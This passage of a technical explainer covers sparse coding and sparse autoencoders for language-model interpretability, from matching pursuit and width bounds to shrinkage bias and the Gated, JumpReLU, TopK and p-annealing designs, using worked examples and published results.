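Feature 2 had a negative readout only because feature 1 lowered it. Once the estimate for feature 1 reaches half of that feature's value, the dot product of the residual with d₂ is 0.15, and feature 2 appears in the second round. The iterations converge to the right features, but both estimates are 0.1 too low. The same penalty would lower a single coefficient by only 0.05. The bias is larger here because the two directions partly cancel, so lowering both estimates together adds less reconstruction error. Refitting the two selected features by ordinary least squares, without a penalty, gives exactly 1 and 0.4.

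A variant called iterative hard thresholding replaces the third step with a rule that keeps the k largest estimates and sets the rest to zero. It does not shrink the estimates it keeps, but the user has to choose k.

Matching pursuit adds features one at a time. It starts with the residual equal to the activation and repeats the following:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every direction and select the feature with the largest result.
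2. Add that dot product to the selected feature's estimate.
3. Subtract the same multiple of the feature's direction from the residual.

Matching pursuit stops when the residual is small enough or after a set number of rounds. On the activation above, it first selects feature 1 with an estimate of 0.8. The residual then has a dot product of 0.3 with d₂ and −0.3 with d₃. Since values cannot be negative, it selects feature 2 at 0.3. If negative values were allowed, features 2 and 3 would tie, and there would be no basis for choosing the correct one. It then returns to feature 1 and raises its estimate to 0.95, and further rounds bring the two estimates closer to 1 and 0.4. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected features after each selection, and here it reaches the exact answer in two rounds.

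The greedy approach works best when a few features are much stronger than the rest. Vompa cites a result that orthogonal matching pursuit does well when the values, sorted by size, fall off steeply, because it can remove the largest ones before they distort its estimates of the smaller ones. When many features have similar strength, interference is more likely to cause a wrong selection early, and that mistake carries over into the residual used for every later selection. Some sparse autoencoders now use matching pursuit instead of the usual single step.

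### Why one step cannot be enough

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that training cannot remove the advantage of iteration. They consider inputs with at most k active features, where k is at least 2, and directions for which exact recovery is possible in principle. An encoder that applies one linear map and then a non-linear function to each output cannot recover the values on all such inputs, whatever its weights. This is because its outputs before the non-linearity are linear functions of the m-dimensional activation, so they can vary in only m independent ways.

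If at most two of the three features in the plane are active, feature 1 is present in every activation that lies strictly between d₃ and d₂ on the side of d₁, a sector 240 degrees wide. A weighted sum followed by a threshold only determines which side of a straight line the activation lies on, so the region it marks as "present" is a half-plane, which cannot match a 240-degree sector. Iterative soft thresholding avoids this limitation because its later steps depend on which features the earlier ones found.

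The theorem is about all sparse inputs together, so one step may still do well on the inputs that actually occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem does not contradict earlier results in which ReLU autoencoders recover features under a particular distribution or close to the right solution.

### How wide a layer must be

A simple decoder needs more dimensions than a sparse search. The required number grows as nearly k² for a fixed linear readout, compared with k log(n/k) for a sparse search. These rates come with different guarantees, and what they imply for a real layer depends on the conditions attached to each. In both cases, the total number of features n enters only through a logarithm.

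Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the linear case and require every readout to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. This is possible if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, because k interfering features then contribute less than ε in total. Random directions for n features satisfy this condition once the number of dimensions is on the order of k² log n/ε².

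The harder half of the argument shows that no construction can use a much smaller width. The responses of the n readouts to the n features form an n × n matrix, whose rank is at most m because everything passes through m dimensions. A matrix with entries near 1 on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, any sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that such pairs are so common that at least 2k features disturb the same readout. At least k of those disturbances have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the features with that sign produces an error above ε. The required width is therefore at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k), even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions.

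Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not change this rate, as Garg and colleagues prove for features that are either 0 or 1. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts, so if its output can separate "present" from "absent", a threshold on the linear readout can too. A ReLU can still greatly reduce the average error when features are rarely active together, as with the two opposite features in one dimension.

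These growth rates give little information about a layer of ordinary size. For the invented example, with k = 34 and ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 180,000 dimensions, far more than the 16,384 needed to give every feature its own axis. The lower-bound theorem applies to this k and ε only if there are more than about 786,000 features.

The worst case is also much worse than the typical one. Vompa drops the demand that the readout work for every combination of active features, and asks how often it fails for one given combination when the directions are random. Without other noise, a width of

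m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This grows in proportion to k instead of k². The example would need about 4,100 dimensions for a 1% failure rate, and its 768 dimensions are enough for 6 active features under this guarantee. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, a closely related Gaussian estimate matched the measured failure rates well once failures were rare. The directions in a trained network are not random, though, and the features that occur together are not a random selection either. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

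By contrast, the compressed-sensing guarantee for a sparse search covers every combination of active features. The decoder finds the set of feature values that reproduces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the directions are suitable, this is the true set when the width is on the order of k log(n/k), or about 210 in the example. Iterative soft thresholding approximates this search, and its penalty λ allows some reconstruction error.

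"Suitable" usually means that D nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The squared length may change by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where δ here is the distortion and must be less than √2 − 1, about 0.41. The condition covers 2k entries because two lists with k nonzero entries each can differ in 2k places. If D nearly preserves the length of that difference, the two lists cannot produce the same activation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions in a plane violate it even for k = 1, with a distortion of 0.5, yet the search recovers any single active feature. A simpler test uses only the largest overlap between two directions, but as Shi and colleagues explain, it can guarantee recovery of at most about √m active features, or around 28 in 768 dimensions.

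| Decoder | Width, up to constants | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | k² log n suffices, (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | error below ε on every input with k active features |
| Linear readout with bias and ReLU | (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | telling present from absent on every such input |
| Linear readout with random directions | k log n suffices | error below ε for a given combination, with high probability |
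| Search for the smallest sum of absolute values | k log(n/k) suffices | exact values on every such input, if the directions are suitable |

The limit of a single thresholding step may also influence what a network learns to store. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies toy models that represent all their features only above a critical width. This width increases with the average number of active features and scales like the compressed-sensing bound. The paper identifies it with the width below which a single thresholding step cannot decode a fixed dictionary. This match is plausible for a model that decodes in a single step, and Elhage and colleagues note that their toy model is less powerful than compressed-sensing algorithms because it decodes this way. A deeper network could in principle spread several rounds of refinement over its layers, and might then pack features more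 densely than one linear readout can separate.

Every method above assumes that D is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural representations and turns to sparse coding, which has to estimate both the directions and the feature values from the same activations.

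## How does a sparse autoencoder learn the feature directions?

Someone who knew the feature directions could find the feature values with a sparse search, and someone who knew the values could find the directions by ordinary regression. Sparse coding estimates both at once. Given a large set of activations x, it chooses one dictionary D for the whole set and a list of values z for each activation, so as to minimise the total of

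‖x − b − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. Iterative soft thresholding minimises the same expression with D fixed. The usual procedure, as O'Neill and colleagues describe it, alternates between searching for sparse values for every activation with D fixed and refitting D with those values fixed. Neither step increases the value of the expression, but the procedure may not find the best dictionary.

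### From photographs to language models

Olshausen and Field introduced this method in 1996 and applied it to natural images. The directions it learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried a simpler method on superposition. They generated artificial activations from twice as many random directions as dimensions, with some features more common than others and some correlated. They then trained a small network to reproduce these activations through a sparse hidden layer. The network recovered the true directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers, since it could in principle have found other directions that reconstructed the data well. This worked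 for values of λ spanning almost a factor of ten, but below that range the network could reconstruct the activations accurately and still get the directions wrong.

Two papers brought the method to wider attention in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied it to a six-layer language model and found the learned directions much easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in greater detail. They preferred an autoencoder to a full sparse search partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because a search might be powerful enough to recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder should be about as good at separating features as the layers that take the activations as input, because it has much the same structure.

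### The standard design

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for z with a formula. The version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder turns an activation x into the latents z, and the decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction x̂. Column dᵢ of D is the direction of latent i, row eᵢ of E holds the weights that detect it, and c contains one bias per latent. For activations with 512 entries and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, D and E have about 2.1 million weights each. Training minimises the average of

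‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This loss has no term for the meaning of a latent or for the language model's output, so researchers can later use both as independent checks.

Training could lower the L1 penalty without switching off any latents. If every direction in D became twice as long and every latent half as large, the reconstruction would stay the same but the penalty would halve, and training could repeat this until the penalty was negligible. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every dᵢ at 1.

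Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss on one batch of activations after another. The reconstruction error is r = x − x̂. Each step changes dᵢ in proportion to zᵢr, so the direction of an active latent turns toward whatever the reconstruction is missing. For example, suppose an activation contains only feature 1, (1, 0), of the three features in the plane, and the only active latent has direction (0.8, 0.6) and value 0.8. With b at zero, the error is (0.36, −0.48). Adding half of zᵢr to the direction and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.92, 0.40), which is closer to (1, 0). Other features in the activation also change the direction, but if they are unrelated to feature 1, their effects largely average out over many activations.

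The encoder learns from the same error. Increasing an active latent's value lowers the loss only if dᵢ·r is greater than λ/2, the soft-thresholding threshold. Each step therefore changes eᵢ and cᵢ to raise the value in that case and lower it otherwise.

Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder for a million steps, using 8,192 activations per step. They drew the activations from 40 million passages, shuffled them so that every batch covered varied contexts, and never used the same activation twice.

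### Dead latents

When the ReLU outputs zero for a latent, neither update changes that latent's weights. A latent that is zero on every input therefore usually stays at zero. Such dead latents waste part of the dictionary. In Conjecture's synthetic data, they appeared when λ was too high or the dictionary had more latents than there were true features.

Bricken and colleagues tried to revive dead latents at four points during training. They reset the direction of each latent that had been inactive for 12,500 steps to match an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They kept the new encoder weights small so that the latent would at first respond only weakly, and only to similar activations. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main run did not activate on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of the latents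 that activated very rarely were interpretable. The researchers suspect that these latents come from the training process and not from the language model.

### Measures of success

L0, the average number of latents active on one activation, measures sparsity. Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs μ. Raising λ usually lowers both L0 and explained variance, so neither number means much without the other.

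Squared error gives every direction equal weight, though the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much its prediction loss rises. They often compare this rise with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

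If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with x̂ is 3.2, and the loss with zeros is 4.0, then the autoencoder recovers 80%. If zeros had raised the loss to 5.0, the same autoencoder would recover 90%. A high percentage can therefore partly reflect how much the zeros raise the loss.

None of these numbers measures whether the latents match the model's features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that would. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track interpretability or sparsity. They ended up relying on a mixture of reconstruction error, how often latents were active, toy models and their own inspection.

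### One linear step and a threshold

The encoder computes each latent by taking one dot product, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. If eᵢ equals dᵢ and the bias is −λ/2, this is exactly the first round of non-negative iterative soft thresholding with a step size of 1. The encoder has no later rounds in which to subtract the features it has found and process the residual.

Using separate weights to detect and reconstruct features partly prevents false readings when feature directions overlap. Suppose that two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a dot product of 0.8. If the encoder used these same directions, feature 2 alone at value 1 would give latent 1 a value of 0.8. Encoder weights of (1, −1.33) for latent 1 still give the correct value for feature 1, but they are perpendicular to the direction of feature 2, so latent 1 no longer responds to it. Bricken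 and colleagues saw this in their trained autoencoders, where the encoder weights of similar latents tilted away from each other. Neel Nanda, whose replication they published with the paper, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction.

Under superposition, an encoder can't tilt away from all the other features at once, so its single step is less accurate than a full search on some inputs, as O'Neill and colleagues proved. They call the lost accuracy the amortisation gap, because the encoder amortises the search by learning one formula for all inputs instead of searching afresh for each. They measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When each method had to learn both directions and values, sparse coding matched the true values more than 10% better than the autoencoder did,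 and the true directions about 10% better. Adding a hidden layer to the autoencoder's encoder let it learn directions about as well as sparse coding but improved the values only slightly.

The comparison on GPT-2 small was less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the activations of one layer. (The error in the table is a normalised squared error.)

| Encoder | L0 | Error | Median interpretability score |
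|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 31 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse search | about 19 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

For the interpretability score, one language model explained a latent from the tokens that activated it most, and another used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate it. The encoder with a hidden layer was sparser and more accurate than the standard encoder, but 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the standard one. The sparse search used fewer latents but had a larger error, so it cannot be ranked directly against the others. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised the sparse search, and they cannot explain why the hidden layer improved interpretability so much.

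They still argue that the worry about overly powerful encoders restricts encoder design too much, because a deep model's activations are themselves the product of many rounds of computation. The scores are evidence against the idea that a stronger encoder must produce less interpretable latents, but they don't settle the original worry, since a latent can be easy to explain even if the model never uses it.

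### Findings in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the neurons' activations. They examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of the autoencoder's latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5, so small values are much weaker evidence of Arabic script than large ones. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which shows that the direction affects the model's output.

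No single neuron plays the same role as the Arabic latent. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. That neuron is also the best match for a Hebrew latent, though the correlation is only 0.1. The autoencoder thus separated the neuron's mixed responses into latents for individual scripts. The Arabic latent's direction is also spread across many neurons. It has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them, and the three largest are negative. Bricken and colleagues consider this a sensible use of superposition, because different languages rarely appear at the same position and so seldom interfere. The autoencoder did not learn exactly one latent per script, however. On the Arabic prefix for "the", the main Arabic latent is often inactive and another one responds.

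The researchers chose these latents because they were easy to test. One researcher also rated a broader sample of 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning that he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, produced similar latents. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

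A control experiment weakens the evidence from high interpretability scores. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder, whose latents had a higher median score than the original ones on an automated test of explanations. Many of the new latents responded to just one token, which made them easy to describe. They did much worse when the test concerned their effects on the model's predictions, and the original latents scored higher there.

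The autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the layer of neurons provides, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues think such figures are overestimates, because removing the whole layer is an especially poor baseline. They mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with far fewer neurons reached similarly high percentages.

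### When the directions can be recovered

Even unlimited data and perfect optimisation do not determine the dictionary uniquely. The latents can be reordered, and the directions can be rescaled if their lengths are not limited. These ambiguities are harmless, but the loss can also favour a dictionary with the wrong directions.

The three directions in the plane provide an example. Suppose that a share p of the activations contain one feature at value 1, and the rest contain two features at value 1. The true dictionary and the dictionary of opposite directions, −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃, both reconstruct all the activations exactly. With the true dictionary, the L1 penalty is 1 for a single feature and 2 for a pair. With the opposite dictionary, these values are swapped because the true directions sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃ and d₁ equals −d₂ − d₃. The average penalty is therefore 2 − p for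 the true dictionary and 1 + p for the opposite one. The true dictionary has the lower penalty only if more than half of the activations contain a single feature. If fewer than half do, the opposite dictionary has the lower penalty, and each of its latents responds most strongly to a pair.

Recovery thus requires assumptions about how the features occur. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume that every activation is an exact weighted sum of feature directions. The weights are never negative, and at most a fixed number are nonzero. The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, but it can grow no faster than a power of the dimension. Under further conditions on how the data are generated, they prove that a particular training algorithm recovers all the feature directions. They believe this is the first such guarantee for training a sparse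 autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, bias adaptation, drops the L1 penalty and controls sparsity through the biases. The encoder and decoder share the same weights, which ordinary training adjusts only to reduce the reconstruction error. At regular intervals, the algorithm checks how often each latent has been active. It lowers the bias of a latent that exceeds a target frequency and raises the bias of one that is almost never active, which also prevents dead latents. For language models, they add groups of latents with different targets, each half the previous one, so that the dictionary can include both common and rare features. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report one of the best available trade-offs between sparsity and error, and directions that vary less with the random starting weights than those of a leading alternative.

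This guarantee is compatible with the amortisation gap, because an autoencoder can learn the correct directions even if its encoder does not recover every combination of values correctly. But the guarantee depends on the data model. A language model's activations may contain curved structure, or features that occur together in ways the assumptions exclude, and the theorem cannot rule this out. Consistent results from different starting weights are encouraging, but a loss that favours the opposite directions in the plane would also give consistent results.

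### Stored activations as a dictionary

Training a large sparse autoencoder is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimate that a dictionary with 100 times as many latents as neurons would need about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoid learning directions by gradient descent and build the dictionary from recorded activations instead. They start with a few common activations and process each new one as follows:

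1. Use matching pursuit to approximate the new activation with a fixed number of dictionary entries.
2. Compute the squared error of the approximation.
3. If the error is above a chosen threshold, rescale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.

A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary and a smaller error. The method has no encoder to train. It uses matching pursuit to find the values both when building the dictionary and when using it, which avoids the amortisation gap of a one-step encoder. It needs about 1% of the training time and data of a sparse autoencoder. Leask and colleagues applied it to activations from the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 3.1, using a single consumer graphics card.

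The savings usually come with lower accuracy. When Leask and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions in two small Pythia models, their method generally preserved the models' predictions better than standard ReLU autoencoders but less well than newer designs. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it did substantially worse than the available autoencoders. They do not recommend it as a general replacement where trained autoencoders already exist.

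A stored activation is also an odd choice for a feature direction because it normally contains several features at once. In the plane, an activation with features 1 and 2 equally active points along −d₃, which is not one of the three true directions. The advantage is that every entry already has a label, the passage and token that produced it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an entry recorded at the word "surprising" responded to expressions of surprise, as its label suggests. Another, recorded at the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, responded to offers of help, not to the word "a". Even with the label, someone still has to work out which of the activation's features the entry detects.

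## Why does the L1 penalty weaken real signal, and what has replaced it?

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder produces one number per latent. Whether that number is zero determines whether the latent's direction enters the reconstruction, and its size determines how much of the direction to add. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) calls these two functions detection and estimation. The L1 penalty helps with detection because it pushes weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks strong latents, even when their features are certainly present.

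### One number for two jobs

Suppose a single latent with activation z represents a feature whose true value is 1, and λ = 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5. Raising z to 1 would remove the remaining error of 0.25 without activating another latent, but it would add 0.5 to the penalty. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage bias, and Wright and Sharkey brought it to wider attention in 2024. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount, λ/2. Goroshin and LeCun had already noted in *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) that a ReLU with an encoder bias acts as a soft threshold for positive values.

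The ReLU causes a related problem that would remain even without the penalty, because its threshold is also the point from which it measures a feature's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is present half the time. Its readout has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, due to interference, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present.

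With a threshold of 0, the ReLU preserves the readout when the feature is present, but it also responds to half of the inputs without the feature. With a threshold of 1, it responds to only 16% of those inputs, but it turns a readout of 2 into 1. Doubling the output corrects that case but distorts others, since 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. Hard thresholding avoids this distortion by passing the readout on unchanged only when it exceeds 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the example only as an aid to intuition and say they have not tested it empirically.

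### Measuring the bias

Shrinkage in the latents makes the whole reconstruction too short. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure this with the relative reconstruction bias γ, defined as the number that minimises the average of ‖x̂/γ − x‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x)

If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too short, and dividing them by γ gives the best correction. For the single latent above, γ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

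Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x directly would be misleading, because even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original when parts are missing. When γ is 1, the average squared length of x̂ equals that of x minus the average squared error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report γ for many autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-7B. The table compares pairs of these autoencoders with similar L0 at layer 20. The residual stream is the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP is the layer's block of neurons. "Loss recovered" again uses zeroed activations as the baseline.

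| Site | Training | L0 | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 10.4 | 0.773 | 91.9% |
| Residual stream | Gated | 10.0 | 1.003 | 96.7% |
| Attention output | L1 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 69.0% |
| Attention output | Gated | 10.1 | 0.997 | 84.0% |
| MLP output | L1 | 24.5 | 0.869 | 82.7% |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 1.004 | 87.8% |

The L1 autoencoders had 196,608 latents and the Gated ones had 131,072, so the L1 method did not lack capacity. A weaker penalty reduces the bias, and in the residual stream it raised γ to 0.874 at an L0 of 46. Shrinkage was also milder in another model, Pythia-2.8B, where several L1 autoencoders had a γ above 0.95.

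However, γ summarizes the whole reconstruction, so it can be 1 even when some latents are too strong and others too weak. It was also above 1 in a few Gated runs and in some L1 runs where most latents had died, reaching 2.18 in one of the L1 runs. A value near 1 is therefore useful evidence only if the autoencoder has otherwise trained properly.

### Why rescaling does not fully repair it

Multiplying all the outputs by 1/γ corrects the average length, but the L1 penalty does not reduce all latents by the same proportion. With λ = 0.4 and perpendicular directions, it lowers every active latent by 0.2, so a value of 2 shrinks by a tenth and a value of 0.3 by two thirds.

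Adding 0.2 back to every active latent would fix this case, but not cases where the latents' directions overlap. If two latents are active and their directions have a dot product of c, the penalty lowers each by 0.2/(1 + c). This reduction is 0.13 when c is 0.5 and 0.4 when c is −0.5. No fixed adjustment is right for every input, because the correction each latent needs depends on which others are active.

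The penalty also affects the directions that the autoencoder learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the size of this effect on a one-layer language model. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained L1 autoencoders and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement that Gated autoencoders achieved. They conclude that Gated training also finds better directions. Wright and Sharkey had proposed fine-tuning after training, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning all the parameters this way loses sparsity or interpretability.

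The advantage in directions looked modest in a further test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a greedy search, a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit, to find latent values for each dictionary. Gated dictionaries did slightly better at most levels of sparsity. But the best L1 dictionary, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 20. L1 training can therefore find good directions if the penalty is weak, but the encoder then activates too many latents.

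### Gated encoders

A Gated autoencoder gives detection and estimation separate outputs. For latent i, with encoder weights eᵢ, it computes

gᵢ = eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ

yᵢ = sᵢ eᵢ·(x − b) + c′ᵢ

and sets zᵢ to ReLU(yᵢ) if gᵢ is positive, and to zero otherwise. The gate gᵢ decides whether the latent is active, and yᵢ supplies its strength. Both use the same encoder weights but have their own biases, and the positive number sᵢ allows them different scales. This adds only two parameters per latent. Separate encoder weights for the two outputs performed slightly worse.

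The gate raises a difficulty for training. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in gᵢ would affect the loss, but an on-off decision has a slope of zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it has none. The reconstruction error therefore provides no gradient through the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work around this with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

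Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction that uses ReLU(gᵢ) as the latent values. The penalty and the second reconstruction together train the gate much like an ordinary L1 autoencoder, so its values shrink. The shrinkage does no direct harm because the final reconstruction uses yᵢ. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values cannot influence the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze this copy, performance fell.

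Running the decoder twice raises the computation per training step by 50%, but at many sites Gated autoencoders needed only about half as many active latents to recover the same share of the model's loss. Part of this difference may come from weak latents that L1 autoencoders leave active but that are easy to prune. In a blinded study, human raters found Gated latents about as interpretable as L1 latents, if not slightly more so. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

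### JumpReLU

Because gᵢ and yᵢ use the same encoder weights, comparing gᵢ with zero is equivalent to comparing yᵢ with some threshold θᵢ. A Gated encoder is therefore an ordinary one-step encoder with the activation function

JumpReLU(yᵢ) = yᵢ if yᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

This is hard thresholding with a separate threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, drop the gate and learn the thresholds directly. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses the same design, with the loss

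‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. A latent costs λ whether its value is 1 or 10, so there is no incentive to shrink it. If the directions are perpendicular, the best threshold is √λ, as in ordinary hard thresholding.

Neither the count of active latents nor the jump in the activation function has a useful gradient with respect to θᵢ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use straight-through estimators, which leave the forward computation unchanged but use an artificial slope to calculate gradients. When yᵢ falls within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold, training treats the jump as a steep ramp with a slope proportional to 1/ε. Otherwise, the threshold receives no gradient. This works because the average number of active latents over many inputs changes smoothly with θᵢ, even though the count for a single input changes in jumps.

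This method gives only an approximate gradient and requires choosing the window's width. A very narrow window contains few examples, so the estimate is noisy, while a wide one includes inputs that a small change in the threshold would not affect. *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU autoencoders reconstruct Gemma 2 9B activations more accurately than Gated and TopK autoencoders at a given sparsity. They also don't need the second decoder pass used in Gated training.

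Hard thresholding also makes the autoencoder discontinuous, whereas language models are continuous. The earlier Gated paper warns that these jumps cause problems for integrated gradients, a method that estimates a latent's influence by adding up gradients along a path of gradually changing activations.

### Selecting latents by rank

TopK autoencoders use neither the penalty nor the learned threshold. Gao and colleagues popularised them for language models in 2024, building on an idea from 2013. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative values among those k. The loss is only the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes this method as replacing shrinkage with a rigid budget and dead latents.

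Gradients pass through the k selected latents as if the selection were fixed. The other latents receive no gradient and can die, meaning they stop activating, so Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains latents inactive for some time to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

Every activation has the same k, however many features it contains. If k is 30, an activation with ten features leaves up to 20 places for interference, and an activation with 60 features loses at least half of its features. The advantage is that k controls L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU one has to try several values of λ to reach a chosen L0.

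BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, applies the budget to a batch instead of to each activation. For a batch of n activations, it keeps the nk largest pre-activations across the batch. The average L0 is still k, but an activation with many strong features can use more than k latents when others use fewer. Gradients pass through the selected latents, as in TopK.

During BatchTopK training, the latents that are active on one activation depend on the other activations in its batch. This would be awkward for analysing a single activation, so after training BatchTopK replaces the ranking with one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated from the smallest values that survived selection in training. The result is a JumpReLU encoder whose latents share a threshold. A shared threshold puts latents that rarely have large values at a disadvantage, while JumpReLU can give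 them a lower one.

### Changing the penalty gradually

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, keep the ReLU encoder and change the penalty. Their method, p-annealing, uses

λ Σᵢ zᵢᵖ

and lowers p during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every positive value contributes nearly the same amount, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. The slope of the penalty is λp zᵖ⁻¹. At p = 0.2 it is 0.11λ for a latent with value 2, compared with λ under the L1 penalty, and 1.26λ for a latent with value 0.1. Strong latents thus shrink much less, while weak ones are under more pressure than before.

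Starting with a low p would create many local optima where training can get stuck. The penalty near zero would be so steep that a latent there could hardly grow, even if growing would eventually lower the loss. Karvonen and colleagues therefore hold p at 1 for 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. They also adjust λ each time p changes so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same. With a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant p.

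Gradients pass through the ReLU as usual, and no second decoder pass is needed. The drawbacks are that training needs a schedule for p and some bias remains, since p never reaches 0. On models trained on chess and Othello games, p-annealing reduced shrinkage about as much as Gated training did. Shrinkage also differed between the games, with γ around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the chess model's loss in some comparisons, but required 50% more computation. The two methods can also be combined by applying the changing penalty to the gate.

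### One latent for both signs

All these encoders produce only non-negative latents. If two features point in opposite directions, the dictionary needs two latents with directions d and −d. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, allow a single latent to represent both. With tᵢ as the dot product of the activation and the latent's decoder direction, and πᵢ = αᵢtᵢ + βᵢ as the gate, the latent is

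- ReLU(gᵢ⁺tᵢ + cᵢ) if πᵢ is above δᵢ⁺
- −ReLU(−gᵢ⁻tᵢ + cᵢ) if πᵢ is below −δᵢ⁻
- 0 if πᵢ lies between the two thresholds.

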